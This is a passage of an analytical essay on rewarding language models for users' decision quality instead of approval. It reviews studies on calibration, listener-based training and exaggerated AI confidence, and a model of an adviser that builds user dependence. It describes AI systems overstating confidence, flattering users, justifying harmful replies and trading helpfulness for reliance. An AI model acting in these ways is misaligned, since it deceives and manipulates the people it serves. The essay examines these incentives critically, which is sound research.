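Human readers would have been too slow and expensive for the second stage, so the team used two small models trained to imitate Claude's forecasts. One listed the possible answers found in a paragraph, and the other gave each answer a probability.

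The terminal example had only two possible answers, but trivia questions have many. If a paragraph never mentions the right answer, the reward falls to its minimum of about −9.2, so a model that is 60% sure of one answer gains by naming other likely ones. But the team also subtracted a penalty when the reader's probabilities didn't add up to 1. A rough calculation from their settings suggests that if the model had no other answer to offer, it would average a higher reward by sounding certain (−3.7) than by saying 60% (−6.0). Training improved calibration despite this flaw, but the flaw could matter to a developer who copied the formula.

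For comparison, Band and colleagues trained another copy of Llama with a reward only for right answers. Crowdworkers then read paragraphs from each model on 1,008 trivia questions. The table shows how often the answer they judged most likely, based on the paragraph, was correct, and the average gap between their confidence and their accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
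| Reward for correct answers only | 59.6% | 40.4 |
| First stage: imitating merged paragraphs | 57.4% | 16.3 |
| Both stages: reward for the reader's forecasts | 60.1% | 11.6 |

Readers' forecasts became much better calibrated without losing accuracy. Most of the improvement came from the first stage, which used no reward, though the second stage further improved both calibration and accuracy.

In some ways, the test makes the method look better than it is. The crowdworkers had instructions to take each paragraph literally and ignore what they already knew. The first model's calibration error exactly equals its error rate, so they read its unhedged paragraphs as 100% certain. *Relying on the Unreliable* found that ordinary users are a little more sceptical of plain statements.

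The crowdworkers could also see the right answer, because their job included marking whether the paragraph's leading answer matched it. They reported what a paragraph conveyed and made no decision of their own. The team chose 15 of them through qualifying tests and later removed five whose readings had drifted too far from Claude's. The remaining workers' readings agreed well with the simulated reader's, but some agreement was required to stay in the study.

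In tests with simulated readers, the method also worked on subjects outside its training, though less well. Calibration error was 21 points on school and college science questions, compared with 44 for the model rewarded only for correctness, and 34 points on biomedical questions, compared with 62. On short biographies, where Claude checked each claim separately, it was 27 points compared with 60. More of the claims were also correct (47% compared with 40%), but the researchers noticed that models trained to express doubt tended to make less precise claims, which are easier to get right.

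Calibration is also only part of what a reader needs. With the simulated reader on trivia, the trained Llama had a calibration error of 11 points and an accuracy of 65%. GPT-4, with no special training, had an error of 22 points but an accuracy of 78%. Someone who had to act on every answer would have done better with GPT-4, even though it was overconfident.

### From forecasts to decisions

Rewarding forecasts makes sense only if better forecasts lead to better decisions. Band and colleagues support this link with a theorem, which is easiest to follow in the case of a user who can either act on an answer or hold back.

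Suppose the traveller loses 1 point if she acts on a wrong answer, nothing if she acts on a right one, and 0.3 points if she looks up the answer herself. She should act on the chatbot's answer only if she is more than 70% sure it is right. If the chatbot is 60% sure and conveys this, she looks up the answer and loses 0.3 points. If it sounds certain instead, she acts on its answer expecting to lose almost nothing, but loses 0.4 points on average.

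By the theorem, if the user's confidence in the most likely answer is calibrated, the threshold that suits her costs will do at least as well on average as any other threshold, and she can calculate her average loss in advance. If her probabilities for all the possible answers are calibrated together, which is a stricter condition, both guarantees hold for any set of choices and costs.

This guarantee concerns the use of forecasts and doesn't ensure that they are informative. A chatbot that was right 60% of the time and always conveyed 60% would satisfy the theorem, but the traveller couldn't tell which answers to look up. The trained Llama avoided this problem on trivia, where its paragraphs conveyed a wide range of confidence levels and the more confident ones were more often right. The theorem also assumes that people apply the right threshold once they have a good forecast. In Steyvers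 and colleagues' experiments, accurate hedging improved people's estimates but not their own answers.

### Answers that a listener should accept

A reward can also score a decision directly. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, trained models on whether a listener accepted or rejected their answers to trivia questions. They ranked the four possible results:

1. The listener accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one (equally good).
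2. The listener rejects a right answer.
3. The listener accepts a wrong answer.

This ranking rewards caution. Suppose, for illustration, that the three levels are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 points. A model that is 60% sure of its answer would average 0.6 points if it persuaded the listener to accept the answer and 0.7 if it led her to reject it. To maximize its reward, the model should sound confident only when it is more than two-thirds sure. Unlike the log score, this reward gives the model no reason to distinguish 70% from 95%, since the listener accepts the answer either way.

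The team used Mistral-7B as the listener in training. They instructed it to ignore its own knowledge, but it did not do so reliably, so they deleted the answer itself from each response. This left the listener to judge each response by its tone, detail and hedges. The speaker model wrote ten responses to each of 10,000 questions, and the team turned these into about 14,000 pairs of better and worse responses for direct preference optimization.

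Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested the result with five people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The participants played a trivia game in which they chose whether to accept each answer from a "teammate". The researchers left out questions whose answers the participants already knew.

| | Before training (79 answers) | After training (78 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right answer | 31 | 30 |
| Rejected a right answer | 6 | 7 |
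| Accepted a wrong answer | 32 | 17 |
| Rejected a wrong answer | 10 | 24 |

The model gave 37 right answers both before and after training, so it had not become more knowledgeable in this test. But people made the right decision 69% of the time after the model was trained, up from 52% before, because they could now judge its accuracy partly from its manner. This test is closer to a real decision than Band and colleagues' was, but it involved only five people and 157 answers, and the stakes were only those of a game.

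The human test did not include a model trained only to answer correctly. In simulations with Mistral as the speaker, the listener gave a right answer a higher chance of acceptance than a wrong one 74% of the time after listener-based training, 58% after training on correctness alone and 54% before either kind of training. The model with listener-based training also did better on TruthfulQA, where automated judges rated 55% of its answers truthful, compared with 39% after training on correctness alone. However, fewer of its answers were informative (90% compared with 97%).

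The figure is lower partly because the model had learned to say "I don't know", which it did for about a quarter of the trivia questions, up from less than 1%. It usually declined questions that the original model was likely to get wrong, but it also declined one about a Diana Ross single that the original had answered correctly.

Because the reward did not depend on whether anyone liked the answers, the model learned to give some rude ones. When asked which month Pearl Harbor was attacked, it answered December with 100% confidence and gave as its reason "Pearl Harbor. Duh." The researchers concede that people may find this off-putting and not want such a teammate. They did not collect ratings, so their results cannot show how much approval a developer would lose by using the method. A company could presumably add a reward for politeness, but it would then have to keep that reward from bringing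 back the confident tone that people prefer.

### Choosing the form of help

Besides changing its wording, an assistant could improve a user's decision by withholding its suggestion, or by giving facts and leaving the conclusion to the user. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) trained a system to choose which kind of help to give. Two of these researchers had also run the experiment on meals and cognitive forcing.

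Participants read about a fictional person, such as an obese 31-year-old cook who wants to become more flexible, and picked the more suitable of two sets of exercises. An expert in human movement had decided the right answers. For each case, the system could offer one of four kinds of help:

- nothing
- an explanation only, such as a note that pilates supports flexibility
- a recommendation with an explanation
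- a button that revealed the recommendation and explanation

In offline reinforcement learning, a system learns from past records without experimenting on people as it goes. The team first collected about 3,400 decisions from 142 people who had received the four kinds of help more or less at random. The system then estimated which kind worked best in each of 64 situations, defined by the fact at issue, the person's knowledge, how much they enjoyed effortful thinking, and whether the AI's suggestion was right.

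The reward for each decision was

r = (1 − λ) × p + λ × d

Here p is 1 if the person chose correctly at the time, and d is 1 if they later answered a question on the same point correctly without help. The system learned to maximise accuracy when λ = 0 and to teach when λ = 1. This let the researchers reward the person's ability to manage alone afterwards, which an immediate rating could easily miss.

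The version trained for accuracy mostly showed recommendations or explanations when the AI was right and withheld them when it was wrong. In two experiments, with 316 and 964 people, participants who used this version made more accurate decisions than those who always saw a recommendation and explanation. In the first experiment, the half of participants who enjoyed effortful thinking more got 75% right with its help. They would have scored about 59% alone, and the AI was right 71% of the time. In the second, the half who enjoyed effortful thinking less beat the AI instead, with 77% against 73%.

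The main weakness is that the system had access to whether the AI was right in each case. Buçinca and colleagues call this simplification unrealistic and say they made it to keep other factors from affecting the results. But there were only two sets of exercises to choose from, so when the AI's suggestion was wrong, the system could have just recommended the other set. A real system would have only an estimate of its own accuracy, and the gains would depend on how good that estimate was.

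Teaching was harder to reward. In the first experiment, only people who were less fond of effortful thinking learned more from the version trained to teach than from the one trained for accuracy. In the second, learning did not differ significantly between any of the versions. The researchers suggest that the second experiment gave people too few practice cases. They also note that the explanations covered facts about exercise but not how to weigh them against each other, which the task required.

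In the second experiment, a version with λ = 0.5 did about as well on accuracy as the version trained for accuracy alone. The experiments also gave little evidence that people liked better help less. People who learned more did not enjoy the task less, and in the first experiment each half of the participants had more trust in the version that benefited them most than in constant recommendations. In the meal experiment, by contrast, people who liked the system more did worse when it was wrong.

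The method adapts to people's personalities, as Williams and colleagues' chatbot did when it gave harmful encouragement only to users described as gullible in their notes. The two systems differ in what they are rewarded for, so it matters who sets the reward. Buçinca and colleagues argue that users should choose the objective and decide what the system may record about them, since an employer could use a score for "motivation to think" against its staff.

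### How the methods compare

| | Band and colleagues | Stengel-Eskin and colleagues | Buçinca and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reward scores | Probability that the reader gives to the right answer | Whether the listener accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones | Whether the person chooses correctly, now or later without help |
| Who decides in training | Two small models imitating Claude | Mistral-7B | 142 people, in past records |
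| Ground truth needed | Answers to related questions | The answer to each question | An expert's choice, and whether the AI was right |
| Test with people | Crowdworkers' readings of paragraphs on 1,008 questions | Five people, 157 answers | 316 and 964 people |
| Result | Far better calibration, similar accuracy | 17 wrong answers accepted, down from 32 | Better decisions in both experiments, better learning for one group in one |

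Unlike thumbs-up ratings, all three methods require a known right answer. For advice on questions without one, such as whether to change careers, a company would have to define a good decision before it could reward one.

The two methods that train a language model also use a simulated person, so the model may learn behavior that works on the simulation but not on people. Real decisions avoid this problem but are expensive to collect. The 142 participants made only about 13 decisions on average for each combination of situation and help, and a chatbot chooses among far more than four possible replies.

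*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains Qwen 3.6 to write explanations that help people make good decisions. In a randomised experiment, people who read these explanations decided correctly an estimated 63.7% of the time. That was over 8% better than with explanations from several other methods, including training on verifiably correct answers and training on an AI judge's feedback. The experiment directly tests whether rewarding useful explanations improves people's decisions more than rewarding correct answers does.

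*ComplLLM* (2026) rewards a model for adding information that a decision-maker doesn't already have. Suppose a doctor has a recommendation from one system, and a language model reads the patient's notes. The model earns a reward for pointing out a fact only if the fact is in the notes and makes a better result possible than the recommendation alone would allow. It also earns a full reward for adding nothing when there is nothing useful to add, so training doesn't encourage it to pad its answer. But the reward measures how much the fact would help an ideal decision-maker, and a real doctor might overlook it or give it too much weight.

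None of the company disclosures described earlier mentions a reward for the quality of users' decisions. The disclosures are incomplete, so a company could be using such a reward without saying so.

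## Would rewarding good decisions stop rewarding reliance?

Rewarding good decisions would not always stop rewarding reliance. When a model is right more often than its users, users may make the best decisions by accepting its answers without checking them. In that case, rewarding good decisions teaches the model to discourage checking.

### When checking lowers accuracy

Suppose the traveller asks questions with only two possible answers, such as whether her flights use the same terminal. The chatbot is right with probability p, and she accepts whatever it tells her, so she is also right with probability p. Now suppose it prompts her to check each answer. She catches a share c of its errors and switches to the other answer, which must be right. But she also wrongly rejects a share w of its correct answers. Her accuracy becomes

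p × (1 − w) + (1 − p) × c

This is higher than p only if

p < c / (c + w)

If she catches 40% of the errors and rejects 10% of the correct answers, the threshold is 80%.

| Chatbot's accuracy | Her accuracy without checking | Her accuracy with checking |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 75% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 85% | 85% | 82.5% |
| 95% | 95% | 87.5% |

The same reward for accurate decisions would teach the 70% model to prompt checks and the 85% model to discourage them.

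The meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the threshold for real people. The designs that made people think raised their accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when it was right, which puts the threshold at an AI accuracy of about 79%. The AI was right 75% of the time, just below the threshold, so the designs hardly changed people's overall accuracy. If people had reacted the same way to an AI that was right 90% of the time, the designs would have lowered their overall accuracy by two to three points.

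A model can do better than always or never prompting the user to check its answers. Suppose the 85% chatbot is right 97% of the time on half its questions and 73% on the other half. If it prompts checks only on the second half, the traveller's accuracy rises to almost 87%. Rewarding good decisions would therefore favour hedging where errors are likely, which ratings often fail to do. But as the model improves, fewer of its answers fall below the threshold.

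The threshold also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If accepting a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the threshold rises from 80% to almost 98%, so a company could keep a good model prompting users to check drug doses by giving more weight to wrong doses that users accept. Counting the time users spend checking lowers the threshold. If each check is as bad for the user as losing 0.02 of a correct answer, the threshold falls from 80% to 76%.

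### Advice that sounds surer than it is

Rewarding good decisions can also favour false confidence. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people two-choice questions about the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, whether a Reddit comment was sarcastic, or a person's income level based on census data. Participants marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the AI's advice marked on the same scale, and could then adjust their response.

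The "AI" was the average response of earlier participants, and its confidence was roughly calibrated. It was right on 78% to 90% of questions, depending on the task, while people working alone were right on 64% to 73%. Most people would have done best to follow it every time. But in the first round of the study, when the team added some noise to the advice, participants changed their response only about half the time.

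The team used several thousand of these responses to train a model to predict when people move their marker and how far. They then searched for the way of displaying the AI's confidence that, according to this model, would most improve people's final answers. The display they found never changed which answer the AI favoured, but it exaggerated the AI's confidence by adding a fixed amount on a log-odds scale. For example, adding 1 on that scale turns a confidence of 60% into 80%.

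In new experiments with 50 people per task, those who saw the AI's exaggerated confidence generally improved more than those who saw its original confidence. When the team repeated two of the tasks in Britain, exaggeration raised final accuracy by 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 points for cities. The benefit was larger on the tasks where the AI was more accurate, as we would expect from the checking threshold.

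A model trained only on users' accuracy could learn to overstate its confidence whenever people gave its advice too little weight. Scoring-rule methods, which reward accurate beliefs in the reader, create the same incentive. Overstating confidence is dishonest and conflicts with Claude's constitution, in which Askell and colleagues write that Claude "avoids conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has". Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their AI can mislead people and do not recommend their method for practical use.

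*Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) takes the more common view that calibrated confidence makes people and AI more effective together. Both views can be true, since calibrated figures help people who know how to use them. The experiments also favoured exaggeration because the AI was better than the participants, none of the tasks called for experts, and nobody used the AI long enough to notice the exaggeration. Someone who learned that "80%" meant 60% would start to discount the figure, and the AI would then have to exaggerate more to have the same effect.

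The team also told participants that the advice was about 80% accurate but gave them no feedback on individual questions, so participants couldn't see how often their own answers had been right. The study therefore doesn't show that exaggeration works better than telling people how their own record compares with the AI's.

### What a score for decisions leaves out

Even an honest model that always improved the next decision could leave its users worse off. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) describes someone who asks an assistant for driving directions. The directions are usually right, so he stops checking them, and a year later he follows every turn and could not work out the route alone. A reward based on his decisions would reflect a year of successful journeys but not the skill he lost. To include that loss, a company would have to test what he can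 do without help, as Buçinca and colleagues did when they based a reward on people's later unaided answers.

Losing the skill can make errors harder to catch, even for someone who always has the assistant. In the traveller's example, c stayed at 40%, but she may get worse at catching errors after a year without checking an answer. Suppose an airport reorganises its terminals and the chatbot's accuracy there drops from 95% to 50%. If she still catches 40% of errors and rejects 10% of correct answers, checking would raise her accuracy to 65%. If she now catches only 10% of errors, checking would leave it at 50%. A reward that scores each decision separately does not reward the model for keeping her in practice before the change.

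For other choices, the right answer depends on what the user values. Suppose two travellers each have a 90% chance of making a tight connection, which would get them to their destination three hours earlier. One is visiting a friend and would lose an afternoon if she missed the connection. The other would miss her sister's wedding. The first should probably take the connection and the second should not, although their odds are the same. A reward that marked one option as correct would teach the model to give one of them bad advice. Rewarding an accurate forecast avoids this problem, because each traveller can weigh the 10% risk herself.

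Some people just want to hand over a task. A man who asks a chatbot to convert a recipe from cups to grams may not want to practise the arithmetic. If the model were rewarded when he later did it unaided, it might turn his request into a lesson. But one request often doesn't show whether a person has chosen to delegate or has stopped paying attention.

### Whether this is paternalistic

Users chose the short, confident answer. If a company trains its model to give them something else because it thinks they should check more or keep up their skills, it is replacing their judgement with its own. *Position*, the paper that calls for language models optimized for well-being, acknowledges a practical version of this objection, which is that people may find such assistants intrusive or moralizing and stop using them.

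One reply is that a click is weak evidence of what someone wants. The traveller clicked on the answer with the 30-minute figure, but she also wants to catch her flight, and telling her about the problem with separate tickets helps her do that. Similarly, the participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments who called a flattering model "objective" had not knowingly chosen flattery. The objection is much stronger when the user understands the risk and still wants the quick answer. Overriding that choice is paternalistic, and if the model is good enough, the user may be right that checking isn't worth the effort.

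*Position* argues that training on clicks isn't neutral either, because it already settles three questions for the user. By default, an answer is judged over the next few seconds, only the current user's interests count, and the assistant's role is to do as asked.

The paper proposes that companies keep their ordinary models but add an optional mode trained for long-term well-being. Its users would choose among a "concierge" that does the task, a "collaborator" that thinks it through with them, and a "coach" that challenges them. The model would have to explain briefly why it disagreed, and the user could overrule it or change its role. The paper considers immediate preferences a reasonable goal for tasks such as summarizing, coding and finding information.

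A mode intended for personal advice would not address the problems that reliance causes elsewhere. The traveller was looking for information, the lawyers who cited nonexistent cases were using a chatbot for work, and coding is a skill that people can lose.

Opting in also requires people to know they need the mode. People who mistake flattery for objectivity may see no reason to choose a coach. *Position* concedes that an opt-in design does not remove all paternalism, because defaults and labels can still steer people's choices.

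The paper's case for judging whole relationships rather than single replies is stronger. The paper describes someone who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest's ambiguous behaviour. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable reply on any one day, but after weeks of such replies, the person may have put off looking honestly at the situation. The paper proposes that the mode detect patterns like this and ask whether the user would prefer a different role. That could help, but the system would have to monitor people and judge when they rely on it too much, which would bring back some of the paternalism that the opt-in was supposed to avoid.

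It is also unclear what the mode would train on. *Position* suggests follow-up surveys weeks later, including established measures such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. These might reveal differences between large groups of users, but one conversation would rarely change someone's satisfaction with life enough to measure. The cheaper options are to score each reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being, or to train a model to predict how a conversation will turn out. Both are proxies, so a chatbot could learn to exploit their errors, as with any reward model.

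### Reliance that people would endorse on reflection

In Claude's constitution, Askell and colleagues propose a test meant to respect both people's wishes and their interests: "Acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection." Their example is someone who asks for code and may not want to learn how to write it. They treat the case differently if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that the dependence is not in their interest. The January 2026 text and the version on Anthropic's website use the same wording.

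The test handles delegation well. The man with the recipe would probably endorse his reliance, while a student who has to take an exam without a chatbot might not. The test also allows for reliance on a model that is sometimes wrong. If the traveller knew that the chatbot was right 85% of the time and that checking would lower her accuracy, she could sensibly endorse not checking.

But the test is hard to apply because it depends on a judgement that the person may never make. Whoever applies it must decide what she should know when she reflects. She may endorse her reliance if she knows only how convenient it is, and change her mind when she learns how often the model is wrong or which skills she has lost. Relying on the model can also affect how she reflects. Some Claude users still defended their distorted beliefs after suffering the consequences, and would presumably have endorsed their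 reliance on Claude too.

A model that has to predict what a user would endorse can skew the prediction in its own favour. When Williams and colleagues trained a model on simulated users' feedback, its written reasoning usually justified harmful replies as good for the user. It might be more reliable to show a sample of users their own records, including the errors they accepted, and ask whether they want to keep relying on the model as much as they do. Developers could then check the model's predictions against those answers.

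Other passages in the constitution set different standards. Its section on honesty says Claude should favour "fostering independent thinking over reliance on Claude", which seems to favour independence even where someone would happily delegate. Askell and colleagues also compare healthy dependence on AI to trust in a good doctor or an encyclopedia, which people can rely on without checking every fact. Such dependence is healthy only if the source is reliable and people's trust responds to how reliable it is. This standard is easier to measure than endorsement, because a researcher can test whether people rely on a model less where it makes more mistakes.

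Exaggerated confidence is a hard case for the reflection test. A user might agree to it if it made her more accurate, just as some people set their watch five minutes fast. The constitution's rule about confidence would still forbid it, and its section on manipulation treats influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign. If the user knew about the exaggeration, she could correct for it and would lose much of the benefit.

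### Reliance that grows over time

A reward that covers a whole relationship can create an incentive that ratings of single answers do not. Oberman studies this with a mathematical model of an adviser and one user. Reliance is the share of her behaviour that follows the advice, and it changes after every round:

next reliance = (1 − δ) × reliance + η × (1 − reliance)

Here δ is how quickly reliance fades, and η is how much the adviser's latest message builds it. The adviser can give the most helpful answer, for which η is zero, or a slightly less helpful one that makes the user more dependent. The second answer gets k fewer points of approval in that round. But under the model's assumptions, people who rely on an adviser question it less and rate it higher, so each unit of reliance adds α points of approval in every later round.

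Building reliance is therefore an investment. If each round counts γ times as much as the one before, it can pay off only when

γ > k / (α × η + k × (1 − δ))

In Oberman's example, α is 1, k is 0.1, η is 0.01 and reliance never fades, so the threshold is about 0.91. With γ at 0.95, the first message that builds reliance loses the adviser 0.1 points. It later gains the adviser 0.097 points in a session of 15 rounds, or 0.102 in a session of 16. The ideal adviser therefore builds reliance in sessions of 16 rounds but never in sessions of 15. If the relationship had no end, the adviser would build reliance for 64 rounds, until the user followed about 47% of its advice.

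The switch between 15 and 16 rounds is sharp because the optimization is exact. The adviser gains only 0.002 points, and real training would probably be too noisy to pick up such a small difference. The result also depends heavily on whether reliance fades. If reliance fell by 5% each round, the threshold would rise to just over 0.95, and the same adviser would never build reliance. Oberman has no data on how quickly real users' reliance grows or fades.

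The assumption that approval rises with reliance is plausible but needs testing. In the meal experiment, people who trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong, perhaps because they questioned it less. But Meta's model, trained on heart reactions, earned approval by saying goodbye, which seems unlikely to make people more dependent on it.

The model also assumes that the most helpful answers build no reliance, but people often rely on an adviser because it has been right before. If helpful answers built reliance as quickly as worse ones, the adviser would have no reason to give the worse ones. The model could also understate the problem. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies earned higher ratings and made people more likely to say they would return. If building reliance doesn't lower approval, even a company that trains only on single ratings could end up with a model that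 encourages reliance.

The loss from reliance in Oberman's example also follows from its assumptions. The user always chooses a difficult task that she values when left alone, and the adviser always steers her towards an easy one that she doesn't value. With good advice, relying more could make her better off. The general model allows for a helpful adviser, but it defines the user's power as what she could still achieve if the adviser turned against her.

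Two other simplifications probably affect the results in opposite directions. The user can only follow the advice or ignore it, whereas a real driver might infer from a suggested detour that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. This leaves out one way advice can support independent thinking. Oberman also leaves out loss of skill and changes in what the user wants, both of which could make growing reliance more harmful.

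Oberman considers limiting how much influence the adviser can have, or regularly erasing its memory so that it has no time to benefit from building reliance. In the example, a reset every 15 rounds would be enough. However, a limit also blocks good advice, and a reset removes memories that make an assistant useful. Checking each message for harm would not work, because a message can build reliance while recommending what the user would have done anyway.

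The model also points to a risk in replacing immediate ratings with long-term satisfaction. An adviser rewarded for one answer at a time has no incentive to give up approval now to increase reliance later. It would have that incentive if it were rewarded for satisfaction over several months and people who relied on it reported more satisfaction.

Rewarding accurate decisions would not remove this incentive. Suppose a user is right 64% of the time on her own and the adviser is right 90% of the time, as in Vodrahalli and colleagues' painting task. Each percentage point increase in her reliance on the adviser then raises her accuracy by 0.26 points. If a message lowers her accuracy by one point in the current round but permanently raises her reliance by one point, the later gains outweigh the loss within four more rounds. The adviser would therefore still be rewarded for increasing her reliance,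 and her decisions would improve as she relied on it more.
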